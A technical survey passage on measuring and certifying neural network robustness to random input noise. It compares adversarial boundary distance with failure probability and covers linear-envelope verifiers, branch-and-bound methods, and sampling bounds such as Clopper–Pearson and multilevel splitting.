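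If 1% of noisy copies are misclassified at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 97.7% lie within 0.43. This is also true of the ball-shaped safe region, whose surface is 5.7 from the clean image. Typical noise has length 5.54, so the median noisy copy is only about 0.16 from the surface, where errors begin.

For each test image, Ford and colleagues attacked 1,000 noisy copies and took the median distance to the errors they found. In all five networks, this distance was already close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate in noise, so only a lower error rate could increase it much. At σ = 0.6, a median distance above 5 would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

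Ford and colleagues argue on this basis that errors in noise are enough to show that a model is insecure. The theorem supports them for noisy images, but for clean images the argument depends on the boundary being roughly flat. They report an MNIST network whose boundary isn't. It was trained on attacks and resisted small changes to each pixel, apparently by rounding pixels to black or white, yet its accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

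*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives a related bound for inputs spread uniformly over the cube of valid pixel values. If one label covers at least half of the cube, the share of inputs farther than t from that label's region is at most exp(−πt²), in any dimension. At t = 1.5 this is less than 0.1%, while the cube's diagonal is 55.4 for CIFAR-10 images.

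The paper extends the argument to attacks that aim for a particular label. Suppose that label covers only 0.1% of the cube. Expanding its region by a distance of about 1.5 makes it cover at least half the cube, and expanding it by another 1.5 makes it cover all but 0.1%. The extra distance doesn't grow with the dimension, so it becomes negligible relative to the size of the cube in high dimensions. But almost all points in the cube look like static, so the bound doesn't apply directly to photographs.

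### Noise tilted towards an attack

In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) measures how often a model fails under noise that lies between random noise and a chosen perturbation. The method takes the direction v of an attack on an image, adds κv to a standard Gaussian vector, and rescales the sum to a fixed length. (This κ is unrelated to curvature or to Zhang and Sun's tolerance.) At κ = 0 the noise has no preferred direction, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The attack's score is the probability of failure under this noise, averaged over images.

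The average cosine between the tilted noise and the attack direction v is about κ/√(d + κ²), so tilting has little effect on the noise's direction until κ approaches √d. Rossolini uses κ = d^(1/4) as a reference value, which is about 7 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. At that value, the noise is 82° from v for CIFAR-10 and 87° for ImageNet.

The paper's experiments covered four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and two on CIFAR-10. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 with perturbations of length 1. Here, PGD is an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and FGSM is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which looks for directions that still succeed in tilted noise.

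| Attack | Success rate | Failure probability at κ = 7 | κ at which failures reach 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 10.8% | 14 |
| FGSM | 63.4% | 23.1% | 8 |
| FGSM with momentum | 99.7% | 31.1% | 6 |
| DN | 95% | 43% | 4 |

PGD has the highest success rate but the lowest score at κ = 7. The ImageNet results were similar, with FGSM often second only to DN at the reference value. Rossolini concludes that a high success rate can be a misleading guide to random noise, and that a weak attack such as FGSM may be more informative. If the boundary were flat, PGD would find the best direction and no other attack could beat it at any κ, so the reversal suggests that these boundaries bend noticeably over a distance of 1.

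A flat boundary also produces the slow rise for PGD that Rossolini attributes to "extremely narrow angular neighborhoods". If the boundary is a quarter of the perturbation's length away, κ must reach about 14 before half of the tilted perturbations cross it.

The reference value is also further from random noise than the paper's description of it as "statistically plausible" suggests. The component of an untilted Gaussian vector along v is a standard normal variable, which exceeds 7.4 about five times in 10¹⁴ draws and exceeds 19.7 with a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁶. An attack that scores well at the reference value has found a broad region of errors, but ordinary noise may still never reach that region.

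Rossolini's own comparison with untilted noise (κ = 0) supports this. Images that fail often at κ = 2 are largely those that fail often at κ = 0, but the match is much weaker by κ = 10. An attack therefore represents random noise only if it still succeeds at very small κ.

The network's confidence may help identify images at risk from noise. At κ = 5, the images that failed most often were mainly those the network classified with low confidence. Confident predictions began to fail in large numbers only at about κ = 50.

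### Training for one measure or the other

If chosen perturbations and random noise test different things, training against one might not help with the other. PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares adversarial training with noise-targeted training across seven datasets and ten network designs. Noise-targeted training minimises a statistic of the loss over random perturbations, such as the average over all of them or over the worst few per cent.

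In most cases, adversarial training did better on both measures. Noise-targeted training gave higher accuracy on clean images and a smaller gap between training and test performance, but less resistance to attacks. The paper also derives a limit on that gap for adversarial training, and the limit increases with perturbation size.

The formula p = Φ(m/σ) suggests why robustness to attacks helps with random noise more than the reverse. If the boundary is flat, moving it further from the image raises p at every noise level. But training can also raise p by removing most of the errors around an image while leaving small pockets of error that noise seldom hits. Robey and colleagues' noise-targeted method, which scored highest under random noise but lowest under attack, is an extreme case.

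A hybrid method in the benchmark searches for the chosen perturbation with the largest region of errors around it, then trains on it. This combines the advantages of both approaches, but training takes longer.

Zhang and colleagues' *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* instead trains a network to maximise a lower bound on p. The bound works because every misclassified input has at least a certain loss, so a low average loss limits how often errors can occur. Such a bound can be very loose. With two labels, a wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69. The running example has an average loss of 0.34 at σ = 0.5, so this reasoning guarantees only that p is at least 0.51, when p is actually 0.977.

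### Choosing between the measures

The boundary distance is the relevant measure for a deliberate attacker. In the running example, an attacker who tries random perturbations ten times as long as that distance would need about 73 million attempts, while one who knows the weights needs a single perturbation a tenth as long. Sutton and colleagues call this a "dangerous situation" for critical systems, because a classifier can perform excellently in every random test and still be easy to attack.

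However, computing the boundary distance exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Attacks give only an upper bound on this distance, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

Testing with random noise can expose a defence that only appears robust. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to resist attacks only because they prevented the attack from finding useful gradients. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test could have raised doubts about them without a better attack. But low error in noise doesn't show that a defence works, because the decision boundary can still be very close to the input.

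For sensor noise, the failure probability is more useful than the boundary distance because it gives an expected number of failures, which the boundary distance alone does not. If a camera takes 30 frames per second and noise changes the label of one frame in a million, independently each time, the system fails about once every nine hours. PRBench also favors average-case measures, arguing that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

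Worst-case robustness can also reduce ordinary accuracy and require arbitrarily many training examples, according to earlier results that Robey and colleagues cite. They show that for some classes of problems, allowing any failure probability above zero removes the need for extra examples and nearly all the loss of accuracy. The proofs cover only those classes, so they don't guarantee the same benefit for photographs.

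A failure probability is only useful as a risk estimate if the test noise resembles the noise the classifier will encounter in use. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, both adversarial training and training with Gaussian noise made CIFAR-10 networks less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network and 55.3% for the adversarially trained one.

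Even file compression can change a network's accuracy on noisy images. An ImageNet network trained with Gaussian noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise in a standard test. On the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as JPEG files, it classified 10% correctly. A risk estimate for a camera should therefore use images that have gone through the camera's own processing, including compression.

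## Lower and upper bounds from linear functions around the network

The formula p = Φ(m/σ) is exact only for a linear classifier. A neural network's score gap isn't linear, but software can find one linear function that stays below it near the input and another that stays above it. The effect of noise on a linear function is easy to calculate, so the two functions give a lower and an upper bound on the label-keeping probability. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues introduced this approach in *PROVEN*. The bounds involve no random sampling, so they hold with certainty if their assumptions do.

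### Building the envelope

Let g be the predicted label's score minus the score of one rival label. A linear envelope is a pair of linear functions, L and U, with L ≤ g ≤ U at every point in a stated region around the input. Researchers designed programs called verifiers to compute such envelopes for worst-case questions. If L is positive throughout the region, no perturbation within it can make the rival win. PROVEN takes its envelopes from existing verifiers, mainly Fast-Lin and its successor CROWN.

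In many networks, the only nonlinear parts are the rectified linear units, which turn negative inputs into zero. Suppose the verifier has established that one unit's input, z, lies between −1 and 3. The line 0.75(z + 1) joins the two ends of the unit's bent graph, so it lies above the graph between them. For the lower line, Fast-Lin uses the parallel line 0.75z. CROWN's adaptive version uses the line z when the positive part of the range is longer, as it is here, and the constant 0 otherwise. Using z instead of 0.75z reduces the area between the graph and the lower line from 1.5 to 0.5. If a unit's range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit is linear there and needs no approximation.

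To build L, the verifier works backwards from the score gap and replaces each unit with one of its two lines. It uses the lower line where the unit's weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative. This leaves a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The verifier finds the ranges of the units with the same procedure, one layer at a time.

A simpler method, interval arithmetic, passes only a smallest and a largest value from layer to layer. If two units equal the same pixel, which lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their difference between −2 and 2, while the linear functions cancel to give 0. *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (2021) notes that Fast-Lin's bounds are tighter than interval bounds for this kind of reason. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), Fast-Lin's worst-case distances on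 small networks were within a factor of two or three of the exact ones, and it ran over 10,000 times faster than an exact verifier. CROWN improved the distances by a further 19% to 20% and took less than twice as long as Fast-Lin.

### From the envelope to a probability

Theorem 3.1 of PROVEN applies when the noisy input x + η always stays inside the region. It states that

P[L(x + η) > 0] ≤ P[g(x + η) > 0] ≤ P[U(x + η) > 0].

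Whenever L is positive, g is also positive, because g is at least as large as L. So g is positive at least as often as L, and for the same reason U is positive at least as often as g.

It remains to calculate the two outer probabilities. Write L(x) = a·x + c, where a is the list of envelope weights. If the noise in each pixel is independent, symmetric around zero and never larger than r, Hoeffding's inequality gives

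P[L(x + η) ≤ 0] ≤ exp( −L(x)² / (2r²‖a‖²) ), provided that L(x) is positive.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms is likely to stray from its average.

If the noise is Gaussian with level σ, L(x + η) is Gaussian as well, and

P[L(x + η) > 0] = Φ( L(x) / (σ‖a‖) ).

For correlated noise, √(aᵀΣa) replaces σ‖a‖, as in the formula for linear classifiers. The upper bound has the same form, with U's value and weights. For example, suppose L is 0.5 and U is 0.8 at the input, both weight vectors have norm 1, and σ is 0.3. The probability of beating this rival lies between 0.952 and 0.996 if L and U remain valid bounds wherever the noise moves the input. For a linear classifier, L and U both equal g, so the lower and upper bounds on the probability both equal Φ(m/σ).

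Hoeffding's inequality gives only the trivial upper bound of 1. It could limit how often U is positive only if U were negative at the clean input. U is positive there because it is at least as large as g, and g is positive because the classifier gives its predicted label the highest score.

### An example with 784 pixels

Suppose an MNIST image has 784 pixels and every envelope weight is 1/28, so the weight vector has length 1. L is 0.5 at the clean image, and the noise is independent across pixels and at most 0.1 in absolute value at each pixel.

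In the worst case, every pixel shifts by 0.1 in the harmful direction. This lowers L by 784 × 0.1/28 = 2.8, to −2.3, so a worst-case verifier can't certify the image. It could certify only changes of up to 0.018 per pixel. But Hoeffding's inequality limits the failure probability to exp(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

The true probability that L becomes negative is lower still. If each pixel's noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, it is about 3 in 10 million. If the noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, it is around 10⁻¹⁸, because most shifts are much smaller than the maximum. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the maximum, so it gives the same bound for both.

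The result depends heavily on the noise being independent across pixels. If the flickering lamp shifts all 784 pixels together, by +0.1 or −0.1, L becomes −2.3 half the time and the guarantee no longer holds. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) addresses cases where the noise in each input, or the dependence between inputs, is only partly known. It propagates a family of possible distributions through the network and returns bounds that hold for all of them.

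### Combining the rival labels

PROVEN's theorem covers one rival label at a time. The bounds for separate rivals combine as they do for a linear classifier with several labels, so p is at least 1 minus the sum of the failure bounds and at most the smallest of the pairwise upper bounds.

With nine rivals, each with a failure bound of 4 in a million, p is at least 0.99996. If the guarantee against each of the nine is 99.99%, the overall guarantee is 99.91%. To guarantee 99.99% overall, each failure bound must be nine times smaller. With a fixed envelope, this lowers the maximum noise that Hoeffding's formula permits by about 10%, so combining the rivals reduces the permitted noise only slightly when failures are rare.

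### How much PROVEN gains

Weng and colleagues looked for the largest per-pixel noise limit r at which the bound against a rival was at least 99.99%. They compared it with the largest r the same verifier could certify in the worst case. The table shows averages over ten test images. All columns except the last use CROWN's adaptive envelopes.

| Network | Worst-case r | r at 99.99% | Gain | Gain with Fast-Lin |
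|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76.1% | 23.0% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.0352 | 47.1% | 8.2% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 33.9% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.00228 | 0.00264 | 15.8% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 10.6% | 1.6% |

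The 99.99% that the paper calls a "confidence" is a lower bound on a probability over the noise, not a statistical confidence level. The gain also comes from comparing two different guarantees, since the larger figure covers only independent random noise, not attacks.

These gains are much smaller than in the 784-pixel example. With that envelope, Hoeffding's formula allows r = 0.116 at 99.99%, which is 6.5 times the worst-case limit. For a CIFAR-10 image with equal weights, the factor would be 12.9. But the example keeps the envelope fixed, and a real envelope has to cover a larger region as r grows. More units then have ranges that include zero, and the gap between the lines around each of them widens. Wider gaps in one layer widen the ranges in the next, which widens the gaps there too, so L falls faster with region size in deeper networks.

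The paper's results at lower guarantees support this explanation. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network, lowering the guarantee from 99.99% to 5% increases r only from 0.00264 to 0.00265. By Hoeffding's formula, the ratio of L's value at the clean image to r‖a‖ must fall by more than 90% over that increase. At a slightly larger r, L is negative even at the clean image, and no assumption about the noise can produce a useful bound. On the smallest MNIST network, the same change in the guarantee increases r by 8%.

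For deep networks, tighter envelopes therefore matter more than sharper probability formulas. CROWN's adaptive lines raised the gain on the five-layer network from 1.6% to 15.8%. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses sampling to narrow the units' ranges further, but its bounds then hold only with a stated statistical confidence.

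### Gaussian noise outside the region

The Gaussian formula is not fully rigorous, because an envelope holds only inside its region and Gaussian noise can land outside it. PROVEN therefore limits the noise level so that 99.7% of the noise falls inside, which it calls the three-sigma rule. In its experiments, it applies the rule to each pixel by setting σ to at most a third of the per-pixel limit.

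A single pixel then stays within its limit 99.73% of the time. But the envelope requires all 784 pixels to do so at once, and with independent noise this happens with probability 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it happens about once in 4,000 draws. So most noisy images lie outside the region where the theorem applies.

The missing probability is easy to count. If q is the probability that the noise leaves the region, then

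P[L(x + η) > 0] − q ≤ P[g(x + η) > 0] ≤ P[U(x + η) > 0] + q.

These bounds are useless at q = 0.88. Reducing q to 0.0001 requires raising the per-pixel limit from 3σ to 5.3σ for 784 pixels, or to 5.5σ for 3,072 values. The required limit hardly depends on the dimension, but the larger region loosens the envelope.

The shape of the region also affects how much a unit's input can vary. Take a unit in the first layer that gives equal weight to all 784 pixels and whose weight vector has Euclidean length 1. Over the cube with limit 5.3σ, its input can vary by 148σ either way. A ball that contains 99.99% of the noise has a radius of about 31σ, and over that ball the input can vary by only about 31σ either way. The cube is better for a unit that uses a single pixel, because the input then varies by 5.3σ over the cube and about 31σ over the ball.

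*Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026), a paper on testing statistical risk models, applies CROWN to Gaussian inputs without fixing a region. Each linear bound on a unit is Gaussian, so the method takes the unit's range to be the bound's mean plus or minus 4.47 standard deviations. It then adds up the chances that each range fails. For 3,200 units with two sides each, the total is 2.5%, which the method subtracts from its guarantee. A sharper version counts only the ranges that the final bound uses.

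This could make the envelope much tighter for images. With 3,200 units and a total failure chance of 0.0001, each range would extend 5.5 standard deviations. For the equally weighted unit above, that is 5.5σ, compared with 31σ for the ball and 148σ for the cube.

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) also handles unbounded noise, but needs only the noise's mean and covariance and replaces the linear envelope with quadratic constraints on the units. The resulting optimisation problem is much harder to solve. In a later comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method ran out of memory on every problem.

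### Dividing the input space into boxes

A single envelope over a large region is loose, but splitting the region into small pieces can give a tight envelope over each one. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses this to compute bounds that keep improving for as long as the program runs. The method, branch and bound, splits a problem into parts, bounds each part, and splits again any part whose bounds are inconclusive.

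Their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability under the noise.
2. Use CROWN to bound the score gap over each box.
3. If the gap is positive throughout a box, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If it is negative throughout, subtract the box's probability from the upper bound.
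4. Cut every other selected box in two along one input coordinate.

For example, suppose a classifier has one input, whose value is 0, and the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1. The label changes when the noisy input falls below −1.6, so the exact value of p is 0.945.

| Latest cut | Lower bound on p | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.841 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.841 | 0.977 |
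| −1.5 | 0.933 | 0.977 |
| −1.75 | 0.933 | 0.960 |

The algorithm cuts an infinite box at points that double in distance from zero, such as −1 and then −2, so the unbounded part soon has very little probability. The probability of any undecided part stays in the gap between the two bounds, so the algorithm never leaves out noise outside a region. For correlated Gaussian noise, it adds a linear layer in front of the network to turn independent noise into correlated noise.

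The lower and upper bounds on p are valid at every step because CROWN's bounds are valid and the boxes don't overlap. Boetius and colleagues also prove that they converge to p under conditions that most problems meet. Convergence requires that CROWN's bounds tighten as boxes shrink, that the algorithm eventually cuts every coordinate and reaches every box with positive probability, and that a score gap of exactly zero has probability zero. The cutting rule that worked best in their tests doesn't guarantee that every coordinate gets cut, but alternating it with cuts along the longest side does, at similar speed. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, and they leave rounding errors to future work.

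Boetius and colleagues tested the algorithm on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that steer uncrewed aircraft away from collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The table gives bounds on the share of uniformly drawn inputs for which a network breaks a safety rule. An earlier program computed the exact shares.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact share and time taken |
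|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

In a separate robustness test on one of these networks, noise affected two of the five inputs. The algorithm took 21 seconds per problem on average, while the program SpaceScanner had taken 33 minutes on faster hardware.

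The number of inputs limits the method far more than the size of the network does. On a set of income-prediction tasks, it solved problems with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes each but took more than an hour with eight. Networks with up to 10,000 units took about as long as small ones, although the larger ones predicted no better and may not have had more complex boundaries. An image has far too many inputs for this approach to cover thoroughly, since splitting the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

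### Better cuts and better use of undecided boxes

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose the cuts. The method runs sample inputs through the network, keeps mainly those whose outputs lie near the boundary, and fits a regression tree, which divides the space into boxes that follow the boundary as closely as possible. CROWN then checks each box. The samples affect only where the cuts go, so the final bounds are still certain. For Gaussian noise, the search covers a box containing more than 99.999% of the probability, and the remaining probability counts as undecided.

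On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the gap between their lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076. ProbStar, an earlier method that tracks sets of inputs through the network, had gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took longer on every network. A basic branch-and-bound program that always cuts the longest side didn't finish within two hours. That program lacked Boetius and colleagues' better cutting rule, so the comparison exaggerates the advance over their full method.

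On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' lower and upper bounds were between 0.08 and 0.65 apart. We can conclude little about the controller's safety from bounds 0.65 apart, though ProbStar's were 0.72 apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

These programs count a box only after they have decided all of it. *SimCert* (2026), which compares a network with a compressed copy of itself, instead applies PROVEN's bounds inside the undecided regions. It also uses both the variance and the range of the noise. In the 784-pixel example with uniform noise, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound that uses the variance, lowers the upper bound on the failure probability from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

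*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds the entire distribution of a network's output, so one calculation covers every threshold on the score. The method first encloses a general network between two networks of rectified linear units, then bounds their output distributions. The bounds converge to the true distribution as the resolution increases.

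### Splitting on units instead of inputs

Worst-case verifiers for large networks usually split on the network's units. Boetius and colleagues called this a promising direction but pointed out that it produces slanted regions whose probabilities require a lot of computation. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) develops a version for random noise.

Their algorithm picks a rectified linear unit whose input range includes zero and splits the problem into two cases, negative input and nonnegative input. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so its slack disappears and the envelope tightens. A single split can divide the input space along a plane that depends on every pixel, and approximating that division with boxes would take an enormous number of them.

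Each case, or branch, is a list of conditions on units. For each branch, the algorithm bounds the probability that all these conditions hold and that the score gap is positive. It gets a lower bound by replacing each quantity with the linear function that makes its condition hardest to meet, and an upper bound by using the one that makes it easiest. Each bound is the probability that several linear functions of the noise have the required signs. Summing these bounds over all branches gives lower and upper bounds on p.

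Wang and Tsiotras prove that these bounds are valid and that the algorithm always finishes. It finishes because a network has finitely many units, and the lower and upper bounds coincide once every unit is linear within every branch. In practice, the program estimates the branch probabilities from random samples, so its published certificates hold with high statistical confidence, not certainty.

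One version of the method always splits the earliest unit whose sign is undecided, because its input is already an exact linear function of the pixels. Another splits the unit that should tighten the envelope most, as long as the linear bounds usually agree on that unit's sign. The first did better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones, where a single layer can have tens of thousands of units.

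Wang and Tsiotras asked whether a network would beat one rival label with probability at least 95%. The table shows how often each method reached a definite yes or no within two minutes. "Input splitting" is the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, and "unit splitting" is the better of the two new versions.

| Task | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | Unit splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
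| MNIST, 2 layers of 256 units | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |

Input splitting is clearly better with five inputs, and unit splitting is better on images. PROVEN settles fewer image problems than unit splitting, but it needs only one envelope and takes less than a tenth of a second.

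The noise in the image tests was extremely weak. Wang and Tsiotras cut off the Gaussian at a ball containing 99.7% of its probability, with a radius of 0.02 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. Restoring the missing 0.3% would lower a 95% guarantee only to about 94.7%. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to σ = 0.00017. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about a twentieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file, and σ for MNIST is about a sixth of a step.

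## Bounding the probability from random samples

Random sampling requires only a network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size, whereas linear envelopes require access to the weights and become looser as the network gets deeper. The direct method is to add random noise to n copies of the input, classify each copy, and estimate p as the fraction that keep their label. A confidence interval then gives lower and upper bounds on p.

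### The Clopper–Pearson bounds

Each copy keeps its label with probability p, independently of the others, so the number K of copies that keep their label follows a binomial distribution. Let α be the chance of error that the tester accepts. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which a count of K or more has probability α. If p were smaller, a count that high would be less likely. The upper bound is the value of p at which a count of K or fewer has probability α.

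*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) states the lower bound this way. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) expresses the same bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters K and n − K + 1, which standard software can compute.

If each copy keeps its label with probability p, all n copies keep theirs with probability pⁿ. When no copy changes its label, setting pⁿ equal to α gives a lower bound on p of α^(1/n). For 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99931, so the failure probability could still be about 7 in 10,000 at 99.9% confidence. At that confidence level, the upper limit on the failure probability is roughly 6.9/n, so it takes about 6.9 million copies without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million fail.

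Hoeffding's inequality, which PROVEN applies to the noise in each pixel, can also be applied to the n results of a sampling test. With confidence 1 − α, the failure probability is at most the observed share of failures plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). The table compares the two upper bounds for 10,000 copies at 99.9% confidence.

| Failures in 10,000 copies | Clopper–Pearson | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 1.86% |
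| 10 | 0.24% | 1.96% |
| 100 | 1.35% | 2.86% |
| 1,587 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 5,000 | 51.5% | 51.9% |

With 10,000 copies, Hoeffding's margin is 1.86 percentage points however many fail, because it allows for the most variable case, in which half the copies fail. The results vary much less when failures are rare, and the Clopper–Pearson bound is tighter in that case because it accounts for the lower variability. Hoeffding's inequality would require 7.2 million copies to match the Clopper–Pearson bound from 10,000 copies with no failures.

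Hoeffding's inequality is nevertheless commonly used for this purpose, according to *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2025). To show with 95% confidence that at most 2% of noisy copies fail, a tester who observes no failures needs 3,745 copies with Hoeffding's inequality and 149 with Clopper–Pearson.

*Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate intervals may overstate robustness when the sample is small or the probability is extreme. For example, the usual textbook interval has a width proportional to √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the observed share. With no failures, its width is zero, so it would put p at exactly 1.

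### Certainty and confidence

Unlike the bounds from a linear envelope, a Clopper–Pearson bound can be wrong, because the sample may happen to contain unusually few failures. In a statement such as "p is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence", the 0.9993 concerns noise the classifier will meet in future, while the 99.9% concerns the noise the tester drew.

With 10,000 test images and α = 0.001 for each, up to ten of the bounds will be wrong on average. To have 99.9% confidence in all of them at once, the tester can divide α by 10,000. This raises the zero-failure limit from 6.9 to 16.1 failures in 10,000, so extra confidence requires few additional samples compared with a tighter bound. The tester must also fix n in advance, because sampling until the bound looks good enough raises the chance of error above α.

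A single changed label proves that failures exist, whereas no number of clean copies proves that there are none.

### Choosing the noise level

In many tests the application sets the noise level σ, but a tester who wants to infer a linear classifier's boundary distance m from p can choose it, and a poor choice wastes the sample. The table shows the expected failures in 10,000 copies for classifiers with m = 1 and m = 2. The last column gives the lower bound on m that a typical sample supports at 99.9% confidence when m = 1.

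| Noise level σ | Failures if m = 1 | Failures if m = 2 | Lower bound on m, if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 478 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1,587 | 228 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 4,602 | 4,207 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 4,960 | 4,920 | None |

The sample doesn't distinguish the two classifiers at σ = 0.1, where neither fails, or at σ = 100, where the expected difference of 40 failures is smaller than the count's standard deviation of 50.

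The estimate of m is most precise when σ is about 0.63m, which makes about 6% of copies fail. With 10,000 copies, the standard error is then 1.3% of m, and it stays below 3% of m for any σ between m/3 and 2m. Since m is unknown, the tester can adjust σ on trial samples until between 0.1% and 30% of copies fail, then draw a new sample for the bound. A network with a curved boundary has no single best noise level, because stronger noise reaches different parts of the boundary.

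### Regression error under noise

Sampling also works for models that predict a number instead of a label. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to a whole test set and measure the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. Their robustness measure is the smallest value that this error stays below with probability 95%. They estimate this value by random sampling, treating the model as a black box.

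The estimate is uncertain. A simple way to get an upper bound on the true 95% limit is to repeat the noise test 59 times and take the largest error. With 95% confidence, that error is at least as large as the limit, because the chance that all 59 errors fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

Noise affects squared error differently from p. For a linear model, noise of level σ adds σ²‖w‖² to the expected squared error, so the increase grows with the model's slope and has no upper limit. For classifiers, Levene and Harris use a squared error on the predicted class probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

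They divide their measure by the error without noise, plot the result against σ, and fit an S-shaped curve. The noise is scaled to each input's spread. The error of a network that predicts cancer death rates doubles at σ = 0.05, and the fitted curve puts it at about 94 times the original at σ = 1. A heart disease classifier's error doesn't quite double even at σ = 1. But the paper's overall index ranks the cancer network first of five and the heart disease classifier fourth, because it rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1. This removes the size of each increase from the comparison, leaving only the noise levels at which the errors rise.

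### Multilevel splitting

Plain sampling requires many copies when failures are rare. To estimate a failure probability q to within about 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures, and so about 100/q copies. In the running example at σ = 0.2, q is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the tester needs about 350 million copies.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduce the cost with multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Their definition of the failure probability remains in use, for instance in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on training. The method has these steps:

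1. Draw N noisy copies and compute each copy's smallest score gap.
2. Set a level that 10% of the copies fall below.
3. Discard the other 90% and duplicate the survivors until there are N copies again.
4. Give each copy many small random moves. Reject any move that takes its gap back above the level, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the copies distributed like the original noise within the region below the level.
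5. Repeat from step 2 with lower levels until the level reaches zero, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

In the running example at σ = 0.2, the levels fall at gaps of about 0.74, 0.53, 0.38, 0.26, 0.15 and 0.05. In the last round about 29% of the copies have a negative gap, so the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.29, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷.

Webb and colleagues typically used 10,000 copies and up to 1,000 moves per copy, or up to 10 million network evaluations per round. With these settings, plain sampling would need about ten times as many evaluations as splitting for the running example. It would need nearly a million times as many for a failure probability of 10⁻¹², because each tenfold drop in the probability adds only one round of splitting.

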